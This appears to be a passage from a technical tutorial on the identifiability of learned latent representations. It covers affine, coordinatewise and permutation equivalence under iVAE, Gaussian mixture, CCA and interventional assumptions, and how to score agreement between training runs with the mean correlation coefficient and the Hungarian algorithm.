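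$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big)$$

Each latent has $k$ sufficient statistics, the functions $T_{ij}$. The parameters $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ determine how the distribution changes with $u$. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, $k$ is 2 and the statistics are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The data are $x = g(z) + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the decoder and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy removed all ambiguity from a similar model by fixing the prior for each label in advance. The iVAE learns its priors, so two runs may learn different ones.

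Write $f(x)$ for the latent vector that the decoder turns into $x$ when there is no noise. The theorem assumes that:

- no two latent vectors give the same decoder output;
- the Fourier transform of the noise density is non-zero almost everywhere;
- the sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each latent are linearly independent;
- there are $nk + 1$ distinct values $u^0, \dots, u^{nk}$ for which the matrix $L$ with columns $\lambda(u^l) - \lambda(u^0)$ is invertible.

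If two such models give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$, then

$$T\big(f(x)\big) = A\,T'\big(f'(x)\big) + c$$

where $T$ is the vector of all $nk$ sufficient statistics and $A$ is an invertible $nk \times nk$ matrix.

The last assumption serves as the diversity condition. It requires 21 values of $u$ for ten Gaussian latents whose means and variances change. If $u$ is a class label, ten classes are enough for four such latents but not for five. The values must also change the latents' distributions in sufficiently different ways. Suppose two latents have mean zero and inverse variances $u$ and $u^2$. Moving from $u = 1$ to $u = 2$ changes the pair of inverse variances by $(1, 3)$, and moving from $u = 1$ to $u = 3$ changes it by $(2, 8)$. These changes are linearly independent. If the inverse variances are $u$ and $2u$, the changes are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which are parallel,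 and more values of $u$ would not help. Khemakhem and colleagues note that parameters generated randomly and independently almost surely satisfy the condition.

The proof has three steps.

1. Remove the noise. The distribution of $x$ is the convolution of a noise-free distribution with the noise, and a Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication. Both models have the same noise, so dividing by its transform shows that their noise-free distributions match as well.
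2. Subtract a reference equation. The logarithm of the noise-free density contains terms that depend only on $x$, terms that depend only on $u$, and the inner product of $T(f(x))$ with $\lambda(u)$. Subtracting the equation for $u^0$ from the equation for each other $u^l$ removes the terms in $x$ and turns the terms in $u$ into constants. The result is $L^\top T(f(x)) = L'^\top T'(f'(x)) + b$, and multiplying by the inverse of $L^\top$ gives the affine relation.
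3. Show that $A$ is invertible. Differentiating both sides at suitable points gives a matrix equation whose left side has full rank, because the sufficient statistics of each latent are linearly independent. That is impossible unless $A$ has full rank too.

The second step repeats the argument for energy-based models, with the sufficient statistics in place of the representation. The theorem therefore shows that the sufficient statistics are affinely related, but the latents themselves may still differ nonlinearly. For example, suppose a model has one positive latent $z$ with density $u e^{-uz}$, the exponential distribution with rate $u$. Its sufficient statistic is $T(z) = z$. A second model uses the latent $z' = \sqrt{z}$, which has density $2uz'e^{-uz'^2}$. This is also an exponential family, with sufficient statistic $T'(z') = z'^2$. If the second decoder squares its input and then applies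 the first decoder, the two models generate the same data. The two sufficient statistics are equal, so the theorem holds with $A = 1$ and $c = 0$, but no affine map relates $z$ to $\sqrt{z}$.

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, show that this relation, on its own, allows any invertible change of the latents, however nonlinear, as long as the statistics and the decoder change to match. Requiring the latents to be independent given $u$ limits these changes to a separate function of each latent.

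If the statistics in both runs are those of a Gaussian, $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, then the latents themselves are affinely related. Kivva and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Sorrenson and colleagues. The affine relation between the statistics makes both $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ polynomials of degree at most 2 in the other run's latents. If $z_i$ had degree 2, its square would have degree 4, so $z_i$ must have degree 1. Gaussian statistics are the usual case in practice, because Khemakhem and colleagues recommend training with Gaussian priors whose means and variances change.

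The published paper extended the theorem to discrete data, but the corrected version of December 2020 withdraws that claim because the proof contained an error. Discrete data such as the black-and-white squares allow only finitely many images, which cannot distinguish infinitely many latent vectors, so the first assumption fails. Based on their experiments, Khemakhem and colleagues still think identifiability may be achievable for discrete data, but they expect it to need a different kind of proof.

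### Mixture priors and piecewise affine decoders

Kivva and colleagues do not need the auxiliary variable. They assume a Gaussian mixture prior, so each $z$ comes from one of several Gaussian distributions, chosen at random. Their result does not require observing which one was chosen or knowing how many there are, and the latents need not be independent. But the decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and applies one affine function in each. Every network with ReLU activations computes such a function.

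If the decoder is also continuous and never maps two latent vectors to the same output, the latents themselves are affinely equivalent across any two perfect fits. The proof first shows that the priors match and then that the decoders do.

For the priors, we can choose a region of the data so small that both decoders are affine on the latent vectors that produce it. An affine function of a Gaussian mixture is another Gaussian mixture, so within that region the data match part of one mixture under the first model and part of another under the second. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The two mixtures are therefore identical, and some affine map carries one model's prior to the other's.

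Once this affine map has lined up the priors, the map that converts one model's codes to the other's is continuous and piecewise affine, and it leaves the prior unchanged. If it were not affine, two different affine pieces would meet along some flat boundary and agree there. Each piece must map the whole mixture onto itself, so one would have to be a mirror image of the other across the boundary. The map would then fold the latent space and send two codes to the same place, which contradicts the assumption about the decoders.

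The theorem excludes the spirals described earlier, which preserve the standard Gaussian but are not affine, because it requires piecewise affine decoders. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's framework, every ambiguity has the form $g_b^{-1} \circ g_a$, which is piecewise affine if both decoders are. A spiral is not piecewise affine, so a ReLU network cannot undo it exactly, although an unrestricted decoder can. The theorem also covers a plain VAE with a standard Gaussian prior, since a mixture may have only one component. If the VAE's decoder meets the theorem's conditions, the only remaining ambiguities are rotations and reflections.

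The restrictions on the prior and the decoder are both necessary. With arbitrary decoders, we can map any two Gaussian mixtures to the same data distribution. With an arbitrary prior, we can take any two injective piecewise affine decoders that cover the data and apply each one's inverse to the data to get its prior. In both cases the two models fit equally well, but in general no affine map relates their latents.

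The condition that different codes give different outputs is also needed. Suppose the decoder is $g(z) = |z|$. An equal mixture of three Gaussians centred on $-2$, $-1$ and 3, all with the same variance, gives the same data distribution as a mixture centred on $-2$, 1 and 3. No affine map turns one set of centres into the other, because the gaps between neighbours are 1 and 4 in the first set and 3 and 2 in the second.

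In a milder failure, two runs can have latents with exactly the same prior distribution but represent individual inputs differently. Kivva and colleagues draw one latent from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on $-2$ and 2, and construct a zigzag decoder in which several codes can produce the same output. A second decoder gives each code $z$ between $-4$ and 4 the output that the first gives $-z$, and is otherwise identical. The prior is symmetric about 0, so both models produce the same data distribution. But codes 1 and 3 in one model correspond to $-1$ and $-3$ in the other, while 5 corresponds to 5. No affine map fits all three pairs, because the only one that fits the first two reverses every sign and would send 5 to $-5$.

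Whether a real decoder is injective depends on its architecture. ReLU replaces all negative numbers with zero, so a decoder that uses it can map different codes to the same output. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant, and a network that uses it is generically injective if its layers never get narrower from the latents to the data. For ReLU networks where almost every output comes from a single code, Kivva and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which different regions of the latent space may need different affine maps.

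If the latents follow a Gaussian mixture and the decoder is piecewise affine, the latents can be identified at best up to an affine map. An invertible affine map turns a Gaussian mixture into another Gaussian mixture, and a piecewise affine decoder that first undoes the map is still piecewise affine. The transformed model therefore meets the same assumptions and produces the same data distribution as the original.

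The theorem also requires an exact fit. Kivva and colleagues count it as an advantage that piecewise affine decoders can approximate any distribution, but the same flexibility lets a ReLU network with enough regions come very close to undoing a spiral. The theorem therefore does not exclude a curved difference between two models that fit very well but not exactly. Kivva and colleagues leave the question of robustness open. Their result also concerns the likelihood itself, not the lower bound that VAEs maximise.

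### Correlated views

A more recent affine theorem covers nonlinear canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which has no decoder and doesn't model the data distribution. Ordinary CCA takes two sets of measurements of the same things and finds the pairs of linear combinations, one from each set, that correlate most strongly. Nonlinear CCA replaces the linear combinations with two neural networks, one for each set of measurements, or view. The views might be a colour image and a greyscale image of closely related scenes.

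Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, assume that each of two views is an injective function of its own latent vector, and that the two latent vectors, $s$ and $s'$, are jointly Gaussian. The networks have as many outputs as there are latents, and each network's outputs are whitened, so they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Training maximises the sum of the canonical correlations between the two sets of outputs.

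By a change of coordinates, we can pair each latent in $s$ with one in $s'$ so that only partners correlate. Let the correlations of these pairs be $\rho_1 \ge \dots \ge \rho_n$, all strictly between 0 and 1. If

$$\rho_n > \rho_1^2$$

then every optimal encoder recovers the whitened latents up to a rotation or reflection. Before whitening, this is an affine relation to the true latents.

The condition comes from a property of Gaussian pairs. If $s_1$ and $s_1'$ have correlation $\rho_1$, then their squares have correlation $\rho_1^2$ and their cubic Hermite polynomials have correlation $\rho_1^3$. Nonlinear functions of a latent therefore correlate less than the latent does. But CCA selects features only by how well they correlate, so a nonlinear function of a strongly correlated latent can displace a weakly correlated latent. With two latents and correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, the best nonlinear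 feature reaches only $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the encoders recover both latents. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, the square of the first latent reaches 0.81, so the encoders recover the first latent and its square but miss the second latent.

Han and colleagues also find this threshold in their simulations. They prove that a regularised version of the method converges to the ideal solution as the dataset grows, provided that training comes close enough to the optimum. They suggest that this theorem partly explains why self-supervised methods such as Barlow Twins succeed. These methods train a network to give matching outputs for two versions of an image while keeping the output coordinates uncorrelated.

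The theorem guarantees agreement with the true latents, not just between runs. When its condition fails, runs can agree with each other without matching the true latents. In the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, the next-best feature after the square is a cubic function of the first latent, with a correlation of 0.73. The best pair of features is therefore unique up to a rotation or reflection. Any two perfectly trained runs would pass the affine test, but neither would contain the second latent.

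## When can the allowance be narrowed to a permutation?

Narrowing an affine result to a permutation requires proving that the matrix $A$ has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. The proof needs an assumption that still holds when the coordinates are reordered, rescaled or shifted, but fails when they are mixed. A standard Gaussian prior is not enough, because it is unchanged by rotations, which can mix the coordinates. The assumptions below all distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions. They are part of the model or the data, although one can also apply linear ICA to a representation after training.

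### Priors whose variances change

Take an iVAE with two Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change with the auxiliary variable $u$, here a class label. With enough labels, the latents $z$ and $z'$ of two perfectly fitted runs are affinely related, so

$$z_1 = a z'_1 + b z'_2 + c$$

Squaring this gives

$$z_1^2 = a^2 z_1'^2 + b^2 z_2'^2 + 2ab\, z'_1 z'_2 + \text{linear terms and a constant}$$

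But the iVAE theorem also makes $z_1^2$ an affine function of the other run's sufficient statistics, which are $z'_1$, $z'_2$, $z_1'^2$ and $z_2'^2$. The product $z'_1 z'_2$ is not among them, so $ab = 0$, and $z_1$ depends on only one of the other run's latents. By the same argument, $z_2$ depends on only one, which must be the other one because $A$ is invertible. The two runs are therefore permutation equivalent. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe, 2020) proves this for any number of latents and reports very similar results for the gamma and beta distributions.

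A rotation fails because it can correlate latents that the prior requires to be independent given the label. For example, if the latents have variances 4 and 1 for some label, rotating them by 30 degrees gives the new latents a covariance of 1.30. Rescaling both latents to equal variance before rotating would avoid the correlation for this label, but not for another label whose variances have a different ratio.

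Khemakhem and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any prior with two or more twice-differentiable sufficient statistics per latent. Each statistic of $z_i$ depends on $z_i$ alone, so its mixed derivative with respect to two different latents $z_s$ and $z_t$ is zero. In terms of the other run's latents, this derivative is a weighted sum of expressions of the form

$$\dot T'(z'_j)\,\frac{\partial^2 z'_j}{\partial z_s \partial z_t} + \ddot T'(z'_j)\,\frac{\partial z'_j}{\partial z_s}\frac{\partial z'_j}{\partial z_t}$$

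where the dots mark the first and second derivatives of a statistic $T'$. Two or more statistics per latent supply enough independent equations to make both the mixed derivative and the product of first derivatives zero. If the product is zero, $z'_j$ can't respond to both $z_s$ and $z_t$, so each latent in one run depends on a single latent in the other. In general this gives only coordinatewise equivalence. The proof also requires the decoder to have second-order cross derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the boundaries between its affine regions. The argument for Gaussian latents doesn't need this condition.

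One statistic per latent can be enough if it is not monotonic, meaning that it neither always rises nor always falls. An example is a Gaussian with mean fixed at zero and a changing variance, whose statistic is $z_i^2$. The affine relation is then

$$z_1^2 = a z_1'^2 + b z_2'^2 + c$$

If $a$ and $b$ were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at $z' = (0, 0)$. But the left side reaches its minimum everywhere on the line $z_1 = 0$, and an invertible map can't map a line to a single point. Neither coefficient can be negative either, because the right side would then have no minimum, so one of them must be zero. The general proof compares dimensions in the same way and requires the decoder's partial derivatives to be continuous.

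### When only the means change

The allowance can't be narrowed to a permutation if the latents are Gaussian with fixed variance and only their means change with $u$. Suppose three labels have means $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and every latent has variance 1. Rotating by 30 degrees moves the means to $(0,0)$, $(1.73, 1.00)$ and $(-1.00, 1.73)$. Given the label, the latents are still independent with variance 1. A second run can learn a prior with the rotated means and a decoder that rotates the latents back, so it fits the data just as well. More labels would not help, because each label's cluster is round and rotation doesn't change its shape. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's model with three such labels had no ambiguity because it fixed the means in advance.

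The derivative argument fails here too. The only statistic is $z'_j$ itself, whose second derivative is zero, so the product of first derivatives drops out of the equations, leaving a condition that every linear map satisfies. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore varied the variances rather than the means in their simulations with one statistic per latent.

The sufficient conditions may be stricter than necessary. Sorrenson and colleagues generated data from two informative latents with five labels, added eight dimensions of weak noise, and scrambled all ten variables with a random invertible network. Their own invertible network recovered the two latents and treated the other eight dimensions as noise. The theorem requires five labels for two such latents, but three gave essentially the same result. In both cases, if the clusters overlapped too little, the network tended to split one true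 latent into several, although more data could sometimes prevent this.

They also trained the network on 240,000 images of handwritten digits. The ten digit labels are enough to guarantee recovery of at most four latents, yet 22 learned latents visibly affected the images. Most were interpretable, such as slant or line thickness, but some partly mixed factors such as width and slant. The true factors behind handwriting are unknown, so this is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data.

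### Non-negative features and squared features

*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem et al.) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to narrow the affine relation. Both apply to representations with no more coordinates than the input, and neither assumes anything about the distribution of the features.

One condition is that the features are never negative and take every combination of non-negative values. With two features, these combinations fill the upper right quadrant of the plane. Rotating the quadrant by 30 degrees moves the point $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.50, 0.87)$, which has a negative coordinate. Any other rotation of less than a full turn also moves some points out of the quadrant.

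Some mixing does keep the features non-negative. Replacing $(f_1, f_2)$ with $(f_1 + f_2,\ f_2)$ is one example. But the first new feature is then never smaller than the second, so the new features no longer fill the quadrant. They can't reach $(0, 1)$, for instance. To map the quadrant onto itself, both $A$ and its inverse must have only non-negative entries. In two dimensions,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac{1}{ps - qr}\begin{pmatrix} s & -q \\ -r & p \end{pmatrix}$$

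If $ps - qr$ is positive, the inverse is non-negative only when $q = r = 0$, so $A$ only rescales the features. If $ps - qr$ is negative, the inverse is non-negative only when $p = s = 0$, so $A$ swaps and rescales them. The proof for more features is similar. It also covers features with other lower bounds, as long as they fill the region above those bounds.

A network can meet this condition by applying ReLU to its outputs, if its earlier layers use leaky ReLU, never get wider and have full-rank weight matrices. However, this result counts every possible input, including ones that look nothing like the training data. Suppose that, on real images, each of two features is always at least half as large as the other. The features then lie in a wedge in the middle of the non-negative quadrant. Rotating the wedge by up to 26 degrees in either direction keeps both features non-negative, so non-negativity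 on real images alone would not rule out such a rotation.

Khemakhem and colleagues include exponentially distributed latents in the exception above, but the quadrant argument rules them out. These latents are never negative and fill the quadrant. The proof rotates the latents, which would make some of them negative, so it doesn't work for exponential distributions.

The alternative condition adds the square of each feature to the energy function. The model then has $2n$ features instead of $n$, and the guarantee requires $2n + 1$ suitable values of the conditioning variable. As in the Gaussian iVAE, squaring a mixture of two features would produce their product, which the model doesn't contain. Here the features may be negative, but they must take every combination of real values. Both conditions give permutation equivalence, with no extra nonlinear function for each coordinate.

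### Gaussian mixtures without labels

For models with a Gaussian mixture prior and a piecewise affine decoder, Kivva and colleagues further require the prior's latents to be independent within each mixture component. The prior must also have two components for which no two latents have the same ratio of one component's variance to the other's. For example, two latents with variances $(1, 1)$ in one component and $(4, 1)$ in the other have ratios 4 and 1.

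Covariance matrices show why this is enough. Let $r_i$ be the variance ratio of latent $i$ in one run, and $r'_j$ that of latent $j$ in the other run, for the matching components. Because the latents are independent within each component, all the covariance matrices are diagonal. An affine map that carries both components of one prior to those of the other must satisfy

$$r_i A_{ij} = A_{ij}\, r'_j$$

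for every entry of $A$. So $A_{ij}$ can be non-zero only if $r_i = r'_j$. Since the ratios $r_i$ are all different, each column of $A$ has at most one non-zero entry. An invertible matrix with this property can only reorder and rescale.

The standard Gaussian prior has only one component, so there are no variance ratios between components and the rotations remain. The condition also fails when clusters differ only in their means, because every ratio is then 1. This matches the exception for the iVAE. If the ratio of two latents' variances is the same in every component, they can be rescaled to equal variance and rotated together without becoming correlated in any component.

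For ten Gaussian latents, the iVAE theorem requires 21 labels, while two suitable components are enough here because the decoder is more restricted. A continuous, injective and piecewise affine decoder already limits the ambiguity to an affine map, so the variances only have to rule out mixing. The iVAE theorem allows much more general decoders, so the labels must also rule out curved maps.

### Sparse connections

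Limiting which parts of the data each latent affects can also single out the axes. Suppose three sensors record $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$, where the two latents are independent. The first two sensors depend on one latent each and the third depends on both, for a total of four dependencies. If we rotate the latents by 30 degrees, every sensor depends on both, and the total rises to six. Choosing the model with the fewest dependencies therefore excludes the rotation.

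Sparsity alone is not always enough. A model with latents $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$ also has four dependencies, because the second sensor records the difference between the two latents, and each of the other sensors records one latent. But these latents are correlated, so requiring independence as well excludes this model.

*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of assumptions in a harder setting, where the noise depends on the latents. In its example, the latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer, the data are a chest X-ray, and the noise is how deeply the patient has breathed in. The disease can affect the breathing, and both affect many regions of the image. The regions therefore remain dependent even when we know the state of the disease, which violates the conditional independence that earlier proofs required.

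Li and colleagues prove that the true latent vector can be recovered up to a smooth invertible map if this departure from conditional independence is small enough. This is much weaker than affine equivalence, since the map may be curved and mix all the latents. Independence and sparsity then narrow the allowance to coordinatewise equivalence. For larger departures, they bound the error in recovering the latent vector as a whole but leave a similar bound for individual coordinates to future work.

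### Interventions

Independence is a poor assumption for latents that cause one another. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues replace it with data from experiments. A perfect intervention on a latent gives it a new distribution that does not depend on its causes, while every other latent depends on its own causes as before.

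Suppose $V_1$ influences $V_2$, and we have two datasets, $a$ and $b$, from two different perfect interventions on $V_2$. The density of the latents is a product with one factor for each latent. Only the factor for $V_2$ differs between the datasets, so the others cancel:

$$\frac{p^a(v_1, v_2)}{p^b(v_1, v_2)} = \frac{p^a(v_2)}{p^b(v_2)}$$

Changing to another run's latents multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio for a given input stays the same. If perfect interventions on a single latent also explain the two datasets in the other run, the ratio must depend on that latent alone. As long as the ratio is not constant over any range of values, that latent is a function of $V_2$. Rotated latents are ruled out because the ratio would depend on both of them.

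Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one such pair of datasets for each latent determines the latents up to coordinatewise equivalence, along with the graph of which latents cause which. The result holds for any smooth decoder with a smooth inverse, and it doesn't require knowing which latent each pair targets. For two latents, ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each is enough, unless the distributions are finely tuned to each other. They also show that interventions can't remove the unknown function that remains on each coordinate.

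Imperfect interventions, which leave a latent still influenced by its causes, are generally not enough to narrow the allowance to a permutation. Let $V_2 = V_1 + U$, where $U$ is independent of $V_1$, and suppose an intervention changes only the distribution of $U$. A model with latents $V_1$ and $U$ then fits the data as well as one with $V_1$ and $V_2$, because the intervention changes a single latent in both. A perfect intervention would rule out the first model. It would make $V_2$ independent of $V_1$, so $V_2 - V_1$, which is that model's second latent, would depend on $V_1$.

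### What each equivalence preserves

Whether narrowing is worth the extra assumptions depends on the use of the representation. One common use is a linear probe, a linear function trained to read some property from the latents. If $f(x) = Af'(x) + c$, then

$$w^\top f(x) + b = (A^\top w)^\top f'(x) + (w^\top c + b)$$

Every linear probe on one run therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives the same output for every input, so the best possible probes are equally accurate. Many people penalise large weights when they train a probe, and the results may then differ because $w$ and $A^\top w$ can have different lengths.

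A probe's individual weights don't carry over from one run to another. If one run has learned the white square's position as $(h, v)$, a probe that recovers the horizontal position exactly has weights $(1, 0)$. If another run has learned $(h + v,\ h - v)$, the weights that do this are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Causal discovery from two observed variables also requires recovering the individual latents. Suppose $x_1$ is a function of a latent noise variable $n_1$, and $x_2$ is a function of $x_1$ and an independent latent noise variable $n_2$. Then $x_1$ is independent of $n_2$, while the other three pairs of an observed variable and a noise variable are dependent. This pattern shows that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and not the reverse. The pattern still holds if we recover $n_2^3$ instead of $n_2$, so coordinatewise equivalence is enough. A rotation usually mixes $n_1$ into both latents, so $x_1$ depends on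 both and the pattern disappears.

Khemakhem and colleagues applied this kind of test to brain scans of regions in and around the hippocampus. The graph they obtained with the iVAE contained two anatomically incorrect links, but both could reflect indirect effects. An earlier nonlinear ICA method produced incorrect links that indirect effects could not explain.

| Does the equivalence preserve... | Affine | Coordinatewise | Permutation |
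|---|---|---|---|
| the accuracy of the best linear probe? | Yes | No | Yes |
| whether one latent is independent of an observed variable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the order of inputs along one latent, up to reversal? | No | Yes, if the functions are continuous | Yes |
| the relative sizes of gaps between inputs along one latent? | No | No | Yes |
| distances between latent vectors? | No | No | No |

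Labelling individual features, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, requires at least coordinatewise equivalence. If the label also implies a scale, so that equal steps in the latent mean equal steps in position, labelling requires permutation equivalence.

Even permutation equivalence doesn't preserve distances, because it lets each latent have its own scale, so an image's nearest neighbours can differ between two runs. Rescaling every latent to variance 1 removes this difference. Under affine equivalence, removing it requires whitening the latents, which leaves only a rotation or reflection between the runs.

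## How is the test carried out on separate training runs?

Researchers train a model several times, encode the same inputs with each run, and measure how well an allowed transformation turns one run's latents into another's. Real runs never match exactly, so the test gives a score, where 1 means a perfect match on the test inputs.

### The procedure

The steps below follow Khemakhem and colleagues, who used this test on the energy-based models of *ICE-BeeM*, and Willetts and Paige, who used it on VAEs.

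1. Train the model several times, changing only the random seed. The data, architecture and training settings stay the same.
2. Encode the same held-out inputs with every run. With $N$ inputs and $n$ latents, each run produces a table with $N$ rows and $n$ columns.
3. Take two runs and split the inputs into halves. On the first half, fit the allowed transformation. This is a one-to-one matching of latents when testing permutation equivalence, and a linear alignment when testing affine equivalence.
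4. Apply the fitted transformation to the second half and compute the score there.
5. Repeat for every pair of runs, and report the average and the spread.

The same row must describe the same input in both tables. Comparing only the overall distributions of the latents is not enough, because two runs can have identical latent distributions but give individual inputs different codes, as in the zigzag example of Kivva and colleagues.

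The split into halves guards against overfitting. An affine map between two sets of 200 latents has 40,200 adjustable numbers. If the two sets were unrelated and we fitted the map on only 251 images, it would explain about 80% of the variance in the target latents on those images and none on new ones. A matching is less flexible, but it can still fit chance correlations. With 100 images and two unrelated sets of 200 latents, the best matching would have an average correlation of nearly 0.3 on the images used to find it. Willetts and Paige report the scores for both halves, so a reader can see how much of the agreement carries over to images not used for fitting.

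With $k$ runs there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the 20 runs that Khemakhem and colleagues trained on each dataset give 190. Willetts and Paige trained ten runs for each setting and reported 55 pairs, but ten runs give only 45 distinct pairs, or 55 if each run is also paired with itself. Including those self-comparisons would raise the averages, because a run always matches itself perfectly. For example, ten scores of 1 would raise an average of 0.60 to 0.67.

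Ten runs give 45 pairs, which are not independent because each run appears in nine of them. If nine runs agree perfectly and the tenth has nothing in common with them, 36 pairs score 1 and nine score about 0. The average is about 0.8 and the median is 1. Readers can't tell from either figure that a single run is responsible for the low scores, but they could from a table of all the pairs.

Some researchers use agreement between runs to choose a model's settings. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) trained five runs for each setting and took the median score over the ten pairs of runs. This method, which they credit to earlier work on disentanglement, requires no knowledge of the true factors. They considered only settings that also reconstructed the data reasonably well, because their theory assumes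 near-perfect reconstruction.

### Four runs to compare

Suppose four runs of a model with two latents encode the same inputs. In run A, the latents $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The table gives the other runs' latents in terms of run A's and shows how each run encodes an input whose code in run A is $(1, 2)$.

| Run | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Code for the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
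| A | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $(1,\ 2)$ |
| B | $-2a_2$ | $0.5a_1 + 3$ | $(-4,\ 3.5)$ |
| C | $0.87a_1 - 0.50a_2$ | $0.50a_1 + 0.87a_2$ | $(-0.13,\ 2.23)$ |
| D | $a_1$ | $a_2^3$ | $(1,\ 8)$ |

Run B swaps run A's latents, changes their scales, flips one sign and adds an offset, so the two runs are permutation equivalent. Run C is run A rotated by 30 degrees, so the two are affinely equivalent but not permutation equivalent. Run D is coordinatewise equivalent to run A, but the relation involves a cube, so no affine map relates them. The scores below are exact values for unlimited test inputs, and estimates from a finite test set would differ slightly.

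### The mean correlation coefficient

Permutation equivalence is usually scored with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) notes that rescaling or shifting a variable does not change the size of this correlation. Permutation equivalence allows exactly these changes to each latent, so only the order of the latents remains to be fitted.

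To compute the MCC of two runs $f$ and $f'$, we first fill an $n \times n$ table with the absolute correlation of every latent in one run with every latent in the other. We then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\operatorname{corr}\big(f_i(x),\, f'_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)\big|$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all orderings of the $n$ latents. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives this formula for three latents and shows that the score also depends on how strongly the latents correlate with each other. When we fit the matching on one half of the inputs, we keep it fixed and recompute the correlations on the other half.

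For runs A and B, the covariance of $a_1$ with $0.5a_1 + 3$ is 0.5, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the correlation is 1. The covariance of $a_2$ with $-2a_2$ is $-2$, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the correlation is $-1$. The other two correlations are zero because $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent. With rows for run A's latents and columns for the other run's, the three tables of absolute correlations are

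$$R_{AB} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{AC} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{AD} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.77 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two latents can be matched in only two ways. For run B, keeping the order gives an average absolute correlation of 0 and swapping gives 1, so the MCC is 1. Without the absolute values, the swapped correlations of 1 and $-1$ would average to 0.

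For run C, keeping the latents in order gives a mean absolute correlation of 0.866 and swapping them gives 0.5, so the MCC is 0.866. The correlations come directly from the rotation because every latent in both runs has variance 1. For example, the covariance of $a_1$ with $0.87a_1 - 0.50a_2$ is 0.87.

For run D, the first latents are identical. The correlation of $a_2$ with its cube depends on the moments of the standard Gaussian, for which $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[a^4] = 3$ and $\mathbb{E}[a^6] = 15$:

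$$\operatorname{corr}(a_2, a_2^3) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_2^4]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_2^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a_2^6]}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.775$$

The MCC is therefore $(1 + 0.775)/2 \approx 0.89$.

An average can hide large differences in how well individual latents match, especially in a model with more latents than necessary. Willetts and Paige therefore sort the matched pairs from the highest correlation to the lowest and plot the average over the first pair, the first two pairs, and so on. If 50 of 200 latents matched perfectly and the other 150 were pure noise, the curve would stay at 1 for the first 50 pairs and then fall to about 0.25. The last point on the curve is the ordinary MCC.

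The two representations need not have the same number of latents. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) compares learned latents with a list of true factors and averages only over each factor's best match, so the extra latents don't count. Some image models represent each image as a grid of vectors, one per region. For these models, Willetts and Paige score each grid position separately by comparing it with the same position in the other run.

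### Finding the best matching

Trying every matching is practical only for small models. Ten latents can be matched in about 3.6 million ways, and for 200 latents the number of ways has 375 digits. Finding the best matching is a standard problem in operations research called the linear assignment problem, which also covers assigning $n$ workers to $n$ jobs, one each.

Matching the most correlated pair first, then the best remaining pair, and so on, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the absolute correlations are

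$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The other matching has an average of 0.8.

Willetts and Paige use the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It always finds the best matching, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^3$. The algorithm finds the matching with the lowest total, so we first replace each correlation $r$ with $1 - r$. Every matching uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers every total by the same amount and does not change which matching is best. The algorithm subtracts until some matching consists entirely of zeros. No entry is negative, so no other matching can have a lower total.

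In the example, the costs change as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

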